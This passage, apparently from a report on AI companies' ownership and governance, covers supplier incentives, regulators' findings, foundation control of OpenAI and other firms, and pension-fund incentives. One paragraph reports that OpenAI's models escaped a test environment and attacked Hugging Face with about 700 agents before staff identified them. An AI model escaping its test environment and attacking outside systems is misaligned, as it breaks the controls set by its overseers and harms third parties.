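because it earns m on the sale and bears only its fraction s of the waste. At an assumed margin of 30%, Google with its 13.4% stake would gain almost 17 cents from every wasted dollar. Nvidia's November purchase amounts to 0.9% of Anthropic. If Nvidia earned 60 cents on the dollar, it would gain about 59 cents. A supplier would prefer restraint only if its stake were larger than its profit margin, which is unlikely for a chipmaker.

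Suppliers need not oppose safety research, because it also uses computing power. A supplier earns as much from a million hours of safety tests as from a million hours of training. It has more reason to resist a smaller model or a long pause. A large cloud company would also lose business in many industries if an AI accident disrupted the economy, so it would bear more of the wider harm than a fund that owns only the developer.

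### Dependence on companies that are also rivals

Cloud companies distribute AI developers' models as well as investing in the developers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that this arrangement lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, and that they might put their own computing needs first. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose both revenue and an investor.

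Cloud companies also depend on the developers they invest in. Lichtenberg reports that the book value of Amazon's private investments rose by $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic shares accounted for most of the increase. An AI slump would reduce Amazon's cloud sales and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time, so a supplier in that position might become less patient just when the developer most needed patience.

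Outsiders have trouble following these connections. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen supply, investment or hosting relationships. Both sides named the relationship in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. Having several competing suppliers is probably Anthropic's best protection, since it can threaten to take its next order elsewhere. Its minimum commitments weaken that threat for the computing power it has already ordered.

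### What competition authorities found

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control over certain decisions, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

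FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for the developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about the developers' technology and business. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

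Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked a narrower question, whether the partnerships amounted to mergers that it could investigate. It cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small, and Google's in November because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control. These decisions came before the much larger investments of 2026, and they concerned control rather than whether suppliers' contracts encourage a developer to grow too fast.

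In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice first proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the demand in March 2025 because a ban could have unintended consequences for a developing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. A forced sale would have reduced Google's influence, but it could also have deprived Anthropic of a major source of money while its computing bills were still larger than its revenue.

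## Placing control in a foundation

Patient investors can later sell their shares to impatient ones. Some founders have prevented this by leaving control of their company to an industrial foundation, a self-governing non-profit that has no owners and holds a controlling stake in a business. The foundation's charter sets out its purpose, often to keep the company going and to support research or other good causes, and the foundation spends the dividends it receives on that purpose. Its board usually chooses new members itself. The charter may also forbid the board from selling the controlling stake, so a bidder cannot win control just by offering a high price.

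The details vary a good deal, even among the best-known cases: Novo Nordisk (the Danish drugmaker that produces Ozempic and Wegovy), the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and the German engineering company Bosch.

| Company | Foundation's share of the stock | Who has most of the votes | Who chooses the people in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | About 28% | The foundation, with about 77% | Mostly the foundation's own board |
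| Carlsberg | About 30% | The foundation, with about three-quarters | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters |
| Bosch | About 94% | A separate industrial trust, with about 93% | The trust's own partners |

The two Danish foundations control their companies through shares with extra votes. At Bosch, the charity receives most of the dividends but has no votes, while the trust has votes and almost no claim on profits, much like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

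A foundation's charter can change when its company needs money. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's shares. In 2007 the foundation lowered this minimum to 25%, while keeping a majority of the votes, so that Carlsberg could issue shares to help buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. AI developers need far more new capital than a brewer does, so the charter of a foundation that controls one should protect its share of the votes but let its share of the stock fall.

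### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as listed companies that ordinary investors own, but they take less risk and grow more slowly. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations did slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. Later research has mostly found no significant difference in performance. Theory predicts worse results, because a foundation's board members gain nothing personally when the company does well, and no shareholder can dismiss them when it does badly.

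Foundation-owned companies seem to have longer horizons. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared them with Danish companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) found that their directors also stayed longer.

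Research spending is harder to interpret because several of the largest Danish foundations own drug companies, which spend heavily on research regardless of who owns them. A fair test would compare foundation-owned drug companies with other drug companies, but Denmark has few of either.

Some of these habits could benefit outsiders. A company with little debt has more left to compensate the victims of an accident, because lenders have fewer claims on its assets. Slower growth might give an AI developer more time to test its models, although faster rivals could take its customers. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance measures. These measures cover effects on people other than shareholders, but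 they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

The foundations may not have caused any of this. Founders rarely create a foundation to own a failing business, and a founder who gives a company away to support science probably already cared about more than profit. Age can also distort comparisons of survival. Suppose every company has a 3% chance of failing each year, whoever owns it, and founders hand their companies to foundations after 30 years. About 22% of all new companies will reach 50, but 54% of foundation-owned companies will, because they had already survived 30 years when the foundation took over. Researchers can compare companies of the same age, but they cannot easily measure how careful or public-spirited the founders were.

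The best evidence would come from founders who wanted to create a foundation but could not for an unrelated reason, such as a change in tax law. Without such evidence, the Danish results show only that foundation-owned companies tend to have longer horizons and that foundation ownership does not ruin companies. They do not show that an AI developer would become more patient if a foundation took control of it.

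Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, also helped pay for the research project, as Thomsen and colleagues acknowledged in a *Corrigendum* (2019). This funding does not make the findings wrong, and the project's conclusions were not all favorable. Thomsen (2018) reviewed evidence from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* and concluded that the model can work financially and serve society, but only with good governance, which is not guaranteed.

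### Why the foundation should keep its distance

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied what good governance means when a foundation owns a company. They compared 113 foundation-owned companies with one another, which avoids confusing the effects of governance with other differences between these companies and the rest. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how far the foundation's structure separates it from the company's management. Distance is greater, for example, when fewer people sit on both boards. Companies with greater managerial distance performed better.

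Their explanation is that a distant foundation acts as a "virtual owner". Its board members did not choose the company's strategy, so they can judge the results much as an investor would, even though they have no money of their own at stake. If the same people approve a $5 billion project as company directors and then review it as foundation directors, they have to admit any mistake was their own before they can correct it.

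Causation could also run the other way, because a thriving company can more easily find and pay two separate sets of directors. Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, so their virtual owner keeps managers focused on profit. The reasoning should carry over to safety, since people who had no part in approving a risky release will find it easier to criticise. But distance only gives a foundation a clearer view of the company, and what the foundation then asks managers to do depends on its purpose.

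### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power abruptly in 2025. The drugmaker's share price had fallen, and the company had recently replaced its chief executive. On 21 October, chair Helge Lund announced that he was leaving after what Fortune (2025) described as a boardroom dispute over the pace of change. Vice-chair Henrik Poulsen and five other independent directors left with him, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Kasim Kutay, the head of the foundation's investment company, was the only one of the eight shareholder-elected directors to stay, alongside four employee representatives.

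Both sides agreed that the board needed new people. Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors* reports that the directors wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reports that the foundation hoped to speed up restructuring and restore the company's momentum. Lund said the two sides could not reach a common understanding. The directors had a reasonable case, because a new chief executive can use advice from people who know what the company has already tried. The foundation also had a reasonable case, because it could not sell its controlling shares and replacing the directors was the strongest remedy it had.

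Shareholders met on 14 November and elected the foundation's candidate, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the company's chair. He already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016. The change took 24 days. It reduced the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend between foundation and company, because Sørensen now led both boards.

Although the foundation can wait decades for a return, it lost patience with a board it thought was moving too slowly. The dispute was about commercial performance, not harm to patients or anyone else outside the company. A foundation that believed an AI developer was falling behind could remove the developer's most cautious directors just as quickly.

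### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and powers

The OpenAI Foundation resembles these European owners in many ways, but it has held its present role only since October 2025, and it negotiated the terms of that role with two state attorneys general.

The most recent official figure for the foundation's stake in OpenAI still seems to be 26%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which put its holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It had begun that year with about $14 million. By September 2026 its equity was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the restructuring. If that figure rests on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake has fallen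 to about 23%.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors regardless of that percentage. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company can change its mission, sell its main assets or, with narrow exceptions, issue other shares that vote on directors.

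Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that either the foundation or a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, though the other shareholders may not dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share counts equally and the foundation opposes a removal with a 26% stake, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. With a 15% stake, the required share falls to about 78%. The foundation would choose the replacements, but directors may still become less cautious if they expect investors to dismiss them for being too cautious.

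### Safety powers and the people who use them

When deciding on safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is an unusually strong duty for a company that needs investors' money. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a director, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

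The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally asked twice for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Few corporate safety bodies can show a similar record, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

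That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairing a crashed server. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The attack happened before any release that the committee could have halted. The committee's authority also covers development, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. The campaign also found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company.

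Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In July, the foundation announced that the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY would join both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are significant OpenAI customers. In September, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the first year, Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board.

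Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two directors serve only on the foundation's board within a year. California calls for one "current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only there. That could require an existing director to leave the company's board, but even the critics at *OpenAI Report Card* accept Christiano's appointment as compliance. Either way, nine people sit on both boards and have to supervise themselves. By Hansmann and Thomsen's reasoning, this is the weakest part of the design, and the foundation's power to dismiss company directors means little while most of the people who hold it are those same directors.

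### A charity that depends on one share price

Almost all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of it is not cash available for grants. A safety delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would have cut the foundation's equity at the end of 2025 by about $7 billion, or 170 times the $41 million it gave away that year. The foundation's directors might sincerely believe that a quick release would help them cure more diseases.

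Novo Nordisk's profits pay for its foundation's grants, but OpenAI is still losing money. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and it will probably have to sell shares to keep giving on that scale. A stock market listing would make those sales easier, which gives the foundation its own reason to want one.

The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The $26.8 billion of rights in the tax filing are presumably this warrant. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the deadline could bias release decisions towards speed. The warrant's terms support this concern, because a delay that only postponed profits could make the foundation lose the whole warrant, whereas an ordinary shareholder would only have to wait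 longer. A warrant without a deadline would have rewarded growth equally well.

### Choices for a designer

A designer first has to decide how much of the company's stock the foundation should own. A large stake funds charitable work and gives the foundation a reason to keep the company alive, but it also means the foundation loses money if caution lowers the company's value. The Bosch arrangement avoids much of this conflict by giving the votes to people who do not receive the money. An AI developer could similarly give a controlling foundation all the appointment rights and $2 billion in government bonds. At 4% interest, the bonds would bring in $80 million a year, enough to employ a hundred safety specialists, whatever happened to the developer's share price. A separate charity could own the shares. In the United States, the foundation's legal form also matters, because tax law generally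 stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so this limit does not apply to it.

Rules on selling a foundation's shares should treat control and money separately. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter forbids it to sell its high-vote shares, while the OpenAI Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. The OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, which is a weaker safeguard than a veto. A better rule would let a foundation sell ordinary shares freely to diversify its investments, but require an outside body's consent before it gave up any control. An absolute ban on giving up control seems too rigid for a business as young as AI, because the company might need to merge with a more careful rival.

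A foundation needs knowledge of the company, which overlapping directors bring. Observers can provide much of it without the conflict of interest. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano can hear the company's discussions as observers without having to defend its decisions. One or two shared directors would probably do no harm. The foundation should also have its own lawyers and technical staff, who could investigate an incident without relying on the managers responsible for it.

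Someone must supervise the foundation, because no shareholder can. In Denmark, a public authority oversees industrial foundations and must approve changes to their charters. In the United States, state attorneys general do this alongside many other duties. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not safety decisions. The agreement also includes a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California and mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides there. An official who has asked a company to expand in the state may hesitate to slow it down, though California is investigating the Hugging Face attack. A supervisor for an AI foundation should have its own technical staff and no role in attracting business.

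The charter should name safety. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could cite that purpose to support either a delay or a faster release. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests on matters of "safety and security" helps, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions those are. OpenAI has also publicly promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it is not. A stricter charter could forbid any training run or release until the foundation's own staff had reviewed the tests, and state that directors who order a delay in good faith never breach their duties. Investors would see these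 terms before they bought shares and could ask for a lower price.

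## Making fund managers act on their clients' horizons

A pension fund that covers today's thirty-year-olds will still be paying some of them in the 2080s, so it should be among the most patient investors. Yet about 30% of the pension funds and endowments in Bushee's sample traded like short-term investors. Delegation explains much of this, because the managers who choose shares on behalf of future pensioners can lose their clients after a few bad years.

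### From the saver to the company

Trustees or an investment committee run a pension fund for its members. They decide how much to put into shares, bonds and other assets, usually with a consultant's advice, and then hire asset managers to do the investing. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) describes the usual search. The fund invites proposals, managers answer a long questionnaire about their staff, fees and past returns, and two to five finalists present to the committee. The winner then picks companies to invest in, with some help from analysts who forecast profits.

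The periods in this table are typical, and individual funds differ.

| Link | When others judge the results | What brings rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | At retirement, often decades away | A pension that arrives in full |
| Trustees | At quarterly meetings, and when actuaries revalue the fund every few years | Respectable returns and no embarrassing losses |
| Consultants | When trustees renew the contract | Advice that trustees can defend |
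| Asset managers | Every quarter, with most weight on the last one to three years | Fees, usually a percentage of the money they manage |
| Analysts | At each company's quarterly results | Accurate forecasts and clients who value them |
| Company executives | At quarterly results, and when their own shares vest | A higher share price |

The members' horizon is lost at the second link, between the trustees and the fund manager. A trustee who keeps a struggling manager will have to explain it at the next meeting, while the benefit of waiting may arrive after the trustee has left. The manager has even more to lose. At a fee of 0.4%, losing one client with $1 billion invested costs the manager $4 million a year.

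Consultants could correct this by telling trustees to ignore a short period of poor returns. Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2014), in *Picking winners?*, studied consultants with about 90% of the consulting market and found that their recommendations depended mostly on soft factors and less on past performance. The recommendations moved a great deal of money, but the study found no sign that they improved returns.

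### What happens after a fund changes managers

The best-known evidence on these decisions comes from the finance professors Goyal and Wahal, who followed 3,400 American pension funds and similar institutions from 1994 to 2003. The institutions hired managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, and the margin then disappeared. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of their study. Managers hired to invest in American shares had beaten their benchmarks, the indexes that clients compare them with, by a total of 12.0% over the previous three years and beat them by 0.7% over the next three. Managers of international shares beat theirs by 15.5% before being hired and 9.8% after.

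Managers the institutions had fired did at least as well as their replacements. According to Institutional Investor, the fired managers were 3.3 percentage points ahead of their benchmarks three years later, while their replacements were 1 point ahead. In their abstract, Goyal and Wahal are more cautious and treat the two groups' returns as no different. Either way, switching managers did not improve returns, even before the cost of moving the money. The magazine quotes a consultant who put that cost at 2% to 5% of the assets moved, though the figure suggested in the draft was only 1% to 2%.

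Scott Stewart and three colleagues found a similar pattern among 7,000 institutional managers between 1985 and 2000. The previous year's top performers attracted almost twice as much new money as the poor performers, then trailed them by 1.9 percentage points a year for three years. Wahal suggested that institutions keep switching managers partly because their staff have to show they are doing some work.

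More recent evidence is milder. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz examined 5,245 hiring decisions between 2002 and 2017 and compared each manager hired with those the institution could have chosen instead. The hired managers trailed by 0.93% over three years. Public pension funds accounted for the whole gap, and other institutions chose no better or worse than chance. Managers with personal ties to the institution were about 18% more likely to be hired but did not go on to earn higher returns.

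### How little three years can reveal

Suppose that a manager's strategy beats its benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points from year to year. If the years are independent and normally distributed, and compounding is left aside, the chance that the manager is behind after T years is

Φ(−2T / (6√T)) = Φ(−√T / 3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

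| Years before the review | Chance that the good manager is behind |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 15% |

An excellent manager therefore fails more than a quarter of three-year reviews. With a fresh review every three years, the chance of failing at least one in nine years is 63%. A manager who wants to keep the client has good reason to hold roughly what the index holds, which makes a large shortfall unlikely but gives up most of the 2 points.

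Clients can still be right to fire managers who fall behind. Suppose half of all managers are as good as this one and the other half lose 1 point a year, with the same variation. A poor manager has a 61% chance of being behind after three years. Only 31% of all managers who are behind are good, so replacing one with a manager picked at random raises the expected return by about 0.56 points a year. If switching costs 2% of the assets, the client needs more than three and a half years to recover the cost. At 5%, it takes nine years. Firing makes sense in this example only if the client keeps the new manager for longer than that.

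### Why clients leave when a patient position looks worst

An investment can become more attractive as it loses money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a specialist who knows this and clients who do not. In its numerical example, an asset that will certainly be worth $1 trades at 90 cents, and a manager puts all the clients' money into it. Other investors then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to about 76 cents, leaving $84.8 million of every $100 million the clients invested.

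Anyone who buys now will earn 31%, compared with 11% at the original price. But the clients see only that they have lost 15%, which might mean bad luck or a bad manager, and they withdraw another $3 million. The manager has no spare cash and must sell part of the holding at the lowest price.

Clients who withdraw after losses are behaving rationally, because they cannot observe the manager's skill and past returns are their best evidence of it. The fear of withdrawals does further damage, because a manager who expects clients to leave after a loss will take a smaller position at the start or sell early to avoid a worse quarter. The manager's own boss may also order the sale for the same reason a client would withdraw.

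Suppose an AI developer delays a model to test it, and the developer's shares fall 20%. If the manager in the earlier example holds 15 percentage points more of the portfolio in those shares than the benchmark does, the fall lowers the manager's relative performance by 3 points and raises the chance of failing a three-year review from 28% to 39%. The manager may agree with the delay and still sell the shares or press the company to hurry.

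The British economist John Kay reached a compatible conclusion in a review of the UK stock market for the government. His summary, *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), blames short-termism on declining trust and misaligned incentives throughout the investment chain. The two causes reinforce each other. Trustees who do not trust a manager check the results more often, which gives the manager less reason to think about later years.

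Kay's remedies relied heavily on persuasion. Manifest, a shareholder voting adviser, lists among them voluntary statements of good practice, a broader code for how shareholders oversee companies, and a forum where investors could act together. CFA Institute's *Kay Review Attempts to Address Short-Termism and Trust* (2012) complained that the review offered no catalyst for a change in behaviour. The complaint seems fair, because a fund manager who follows a statement of good practice can still lose a client after three bad years.

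### Longer mandates and slower fees

The most direct remedy is to lengthen the mandate, the contract under which an asset manager invests a client's money. In the example, moving the review from year three to year ten cuts the chance of wrongly firing the good manager by almost half. But a client with a poor manager then keeps that manager for seven more years, at an expected cost of 7 points. Shleifer and Vishny say this risk is why restrictions on withdrawal are uncommon.

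A client can reduce the drawbacks of a long mandate by keeping the right to leave for reasons other than returns. The mandate could run for ten years but let the client leave early if the lead manager resigns, the firm abandons the agreed strategy or the portfolio breaches a risk limit. Trustees would then spend their quarterly meetings checking whether the manager is still doing the job they hired it for.

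Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of long mandates at pension funds. The nearest evidence comes from hedge funds, some of which bar clients from withdrawing money for a time. Hombert and Thesmar (2014) found that funds with such restrictions recovered faster after a bad year, as we would expect if the restrictions let managers hold on to cheap assets. But these funds' returns also varied more, and clients may accept restrictions mainly from managers they already think are good. Hedge funds also trade faster than pension funds, so the result supports a ten-year mandate only indirectly.

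Clients can also base performance fees on several years of results. Suppose a manager of $1 billion earns 20% of any gain over the benchmark, then beats it by 10 points in the first year and trails it by 10 points in the second. An annual fee pays $20 million for the first year, even though the client is no further ahead of the benchmark after two, whereas a fee based on both years together pays nothing. But managers have salaries to pay in the meantime, so a small firm may reject the terms or want a higher fixed fee. Performance fees also do not reliably separate skilled managers from lucky ones, because an unskilled manager without a better offer will accept the same contract and hope for a good run.

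### Fewer trades, and a portfolio unlike the index

Some clients limit turnover, the proportion of the portfolio that a manager may trade each year. Lower turnover saves trading costs, but on its own it is a poor sign of patience. Cremers and Pareek (2013), in *Patient Capital Outperformance*, compared American mutual funds between 1990 and 2013 by how long they held their shares and how far their portfolios differed from the benchmark. They measured the difference as

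active share = ½ × Σ |weight in the fund − weight in the benchmark|

The sum covers every stock in either portfolio. If AI developers make up 10% of an index, a fund that leaves them all out and otherwise copies the index has an active share of only 10%.

The median fund held a share for 14 months. Funds that generally held shares for more than two years and had an active share of at least 90% beat their benchmarks by 2.05% a year after costs, about the same advantage as the good manager in the example. Funds with the shortest holding periods lost 1.44% a year. Holding shares for a long time did not help by itself, since long-holding funds that resembled the index did about 3 points a year worse than those that differed from it. A turnover limit may therefore only encourage a manager to copy the index while charging fees for active management.

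The 2.05% falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though another way of adjusting for risk gave a clearer result of 2.22%. Cremers and Pareek could also explain the gain by the managers' preference for profitable, stable companies that were less risky than the market. A young AI developer whose value rests on profits many years away is nearly the opposite of such a company. The study is a reason to give careful stock-pickers more time, but it isn't evidence that holding AI shares for longer will be profitable.

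Institutions in the top fifth for both patience and distinctiveness held only 1.6% of all institutional shareholdings at the end of 2011. Cremers and Pareek think this scarcity may be why the strategy paid off, because few managers can last long enough to see the returns. If so, the advantage would shrink as more pension funds adopted longer mandates.

### Managing money in-house and judging it as a whole

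A pension fund can shorten the chain of intermediaries by employing its own investment staff. Suppose that outside managers charge 0.4% of assets a year and an internal team costs 0.1%. A $50 billion fund would save $150 million a year by switching, but a $500 million fund pays only $2 million in fees, too little to hire much of a team. Goyal and Wahal's 2006 draft found that large institutions were better than small ones at choosing outside managers, so the funds best able to bring the work in-house may also have the least need to.

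In-house managers cannot lose the client, but trustees who would have fired an outside firm after three years may fire them too. At public funds, voters and politicians may also object to paying an employee as much as a private firm would.

Trustees can also judge the portfolio as a whole. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among ten managers as good as the one in the example, and that their results are independent. After three years, there is a 96% chance that at least one is behind, so trustees who review each manager separately will almost always find someone to fire. The chance that the ten are behind as a group is only 3%.

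However, a good overall result can hide a manager who adds nothing. The steadiness of the combined result also depends on the managers making different bets. If all ten hold more AI shares than their benchmarks do, a fall in AI share prices will put them all behind at once, and the combined result will be little steadier than any one manager's. Trustees who judge the whole portfolio are at least likely to notice this shared bet, whereas trustees who review each manager separately could consider each AI holding reasonable.

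### What index funds change

An index fund buys every stock in an index in proportion to its weight and holds it for as long as it stays in the index. Nobody fires the fund's manager for trailing the market, which removes most of the pressure described so far. By 2018, index funds owned more than a fifth of the shares in American public companies, according to Bebchuk and Hirst (2018). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the business.

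Supporters expect index fund managers to oversee companies well because they have large stakes, cannot sell a badly run company, and have clients who often invest for decades. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) reply in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that managers' own incentives give them little reason to do so. For example, a manager might hold 5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion and charge a fee of 0.05% a year. Oversight that raised the developer's value by 1% would bring the manager's clients $750 million but add only $375,000 a year to the manager's fees, about enough to employ one good specialist.

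If an index fund manager's oversight made a company more valuable, rival index funds holding that company would get the same gain without paying for the work. The oversight would therefore not attract clients, who mostly choose index funds for their low fees. Bebchuk and Hirst predict that index fund managers will spend too little on oversight and defer too much to company executives, and they find that the managers' behaviour broadly fits this prediction. Managers may defer partly because companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, and a manager who opposes the executives could lose that business. Lawsuits over retirement plans have made such retaliation harder, however.

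Bebchuk and Hirst compare index funds' oversight with what would serve the funds' clients best. They still think that index funds oversee companies better than scattered individual shareholders would, and they do not claim that actively managed funds do better. An index fund that owns shares in an AI developer will not demand a quick profit, but it may not ask many questions either.

The same problem weakens the hope that owners of the whole market will restrain a dangerous developer. Suppose an index manager runs $5 trillion of shares at a fee of 0.05%, and a safety measure would cut the chance of a 10% market crash by one in two thousand. The measure would be worth an expected $250 million to the clients, but only $125,000 a year in fees to the manager. The clients are universal owners, but the firm that acts for them has almost none of their financial interest in safety.

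### Pension money in listed AI developers

Index funds have held Alphabet and Meta for years, and new rules let some indexes add newly listed companies much sooner. Just before SpaceX listed, Fortune (2026) reported that Nasdaq had cut the minimum wait for its Nasdaq-100 index from three months to 15 trading days and that the index provider FTSE Russell had cut its own to five, while S&P had kept its waiting rules for the S&P 500. Under Nasdaq's new rule, Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 around 10 December 2026, five days before the next large release of its locked-up shares.

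InvestmentNews' *Mega-IPOs set to force reckoning for mutual funds, ETFs as indexes reshuffle* (2026) expected the listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to set off billions of dollars of trades by funds that follow indexes. These funds must buy at the market price, whatever their managers think of it. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) says that the 15-day wait lets the earliest price swings pass and gives funds time to adjust at low cost. The wait is too short for anyone to assess the company's safety. A saver can own part of an AI developer within weeks of its listing even though nobody in the investment chain has decided it is a good company to own for thirty years.

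Fast entry also puts pressure on managers who choose their own shares. If a developer makes up 2% of the index and its share price doubles, a manager who left it out because the developer's testing looked careless falls 2 points behind the index, which equals a year's expected advantage in the earlier example. Managers with doubts may buy the shares anyway to protect themselves at the next review. Trustees who want managers to act on such doubts could tell them in advance that this gap will be left out of the three-year comparison and reported separately over ten years.

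A mandate could similarly state that a fall in the share price after a safety delay will not trigger a review. Neither clause addresses harm to people outside the company. If the trustees want the manager to count losses in the rest of the members' portfolio, or harm that never affects a share price, they have to write that into the mandate, pay for the extra work, and accept that returns may be lower.

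## Giving extra votes to long-held shares

A listed AI developer cannot choose who buys its shares, but it can use tenure voting to reward long-term holders. Under this system, a share gains extra votes once the same owner has held it for a minimum time. Such shares, known as loyalty shares, carry the same claim on profits as any other. Supporters hope the extra votes will persuade investors to hold for longer and will shift power towards those who would have held anyway, though power can shift this way even if no one holds for longer.

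### The terms of a scheme

The company first sets how long shareholders must hold their shares and how many votes each share then carries. The usual rule in France, Italy and Belgium is two votes per share after two years, but some companies require a longer wait or grant more votes. *Loyalty Voting Structures* (Becht, 2024) gives several examples, with figures from 2022 and 2023.

| Company | Wait | Votes per share | Largest holder | Its share of the stock | Its share of the votes |
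| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engie, a French utility | 2 years | 2 | French state | 23.6% | 33.6% |
| Groupe Bruxelles Lambert, a Belgian holding company | 2 years | 2 | Pargesa, a Swiss holding company | 29.8% | 44.3% |
| Pernod Ricard, a French drinks company | 10 years | 2 | The Ricard family's company | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Campari, a drinks company that moved from Italy to the Netherlands | 2, 5 and 10 years | 2, 5 and 10 | Lagfin, a holding company | 54.2% | 68.6% |

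A sale restarts the holding period, so a founder cannot sell the extra votes along with the shares. Most schemes exempt transfers to heirs and close relatives.

The company also has to know how long each investor has held its shares. In Europe, investors who want the extra votes must enter their shares in a register under their own name, and they lose the votes if they move the shares back into the ordinary trading system. Most large institutions hold shares through intermediaries and cannot easily register. BlackRock owned about 4.4% of Engie in 2020, 2021 and 2022, long enough to qualify, but had only about 3.4% of the votes. At Campari, shareholders other than Lagfin and the company had registered about 1% of their shares for long enough to earn extra votes.

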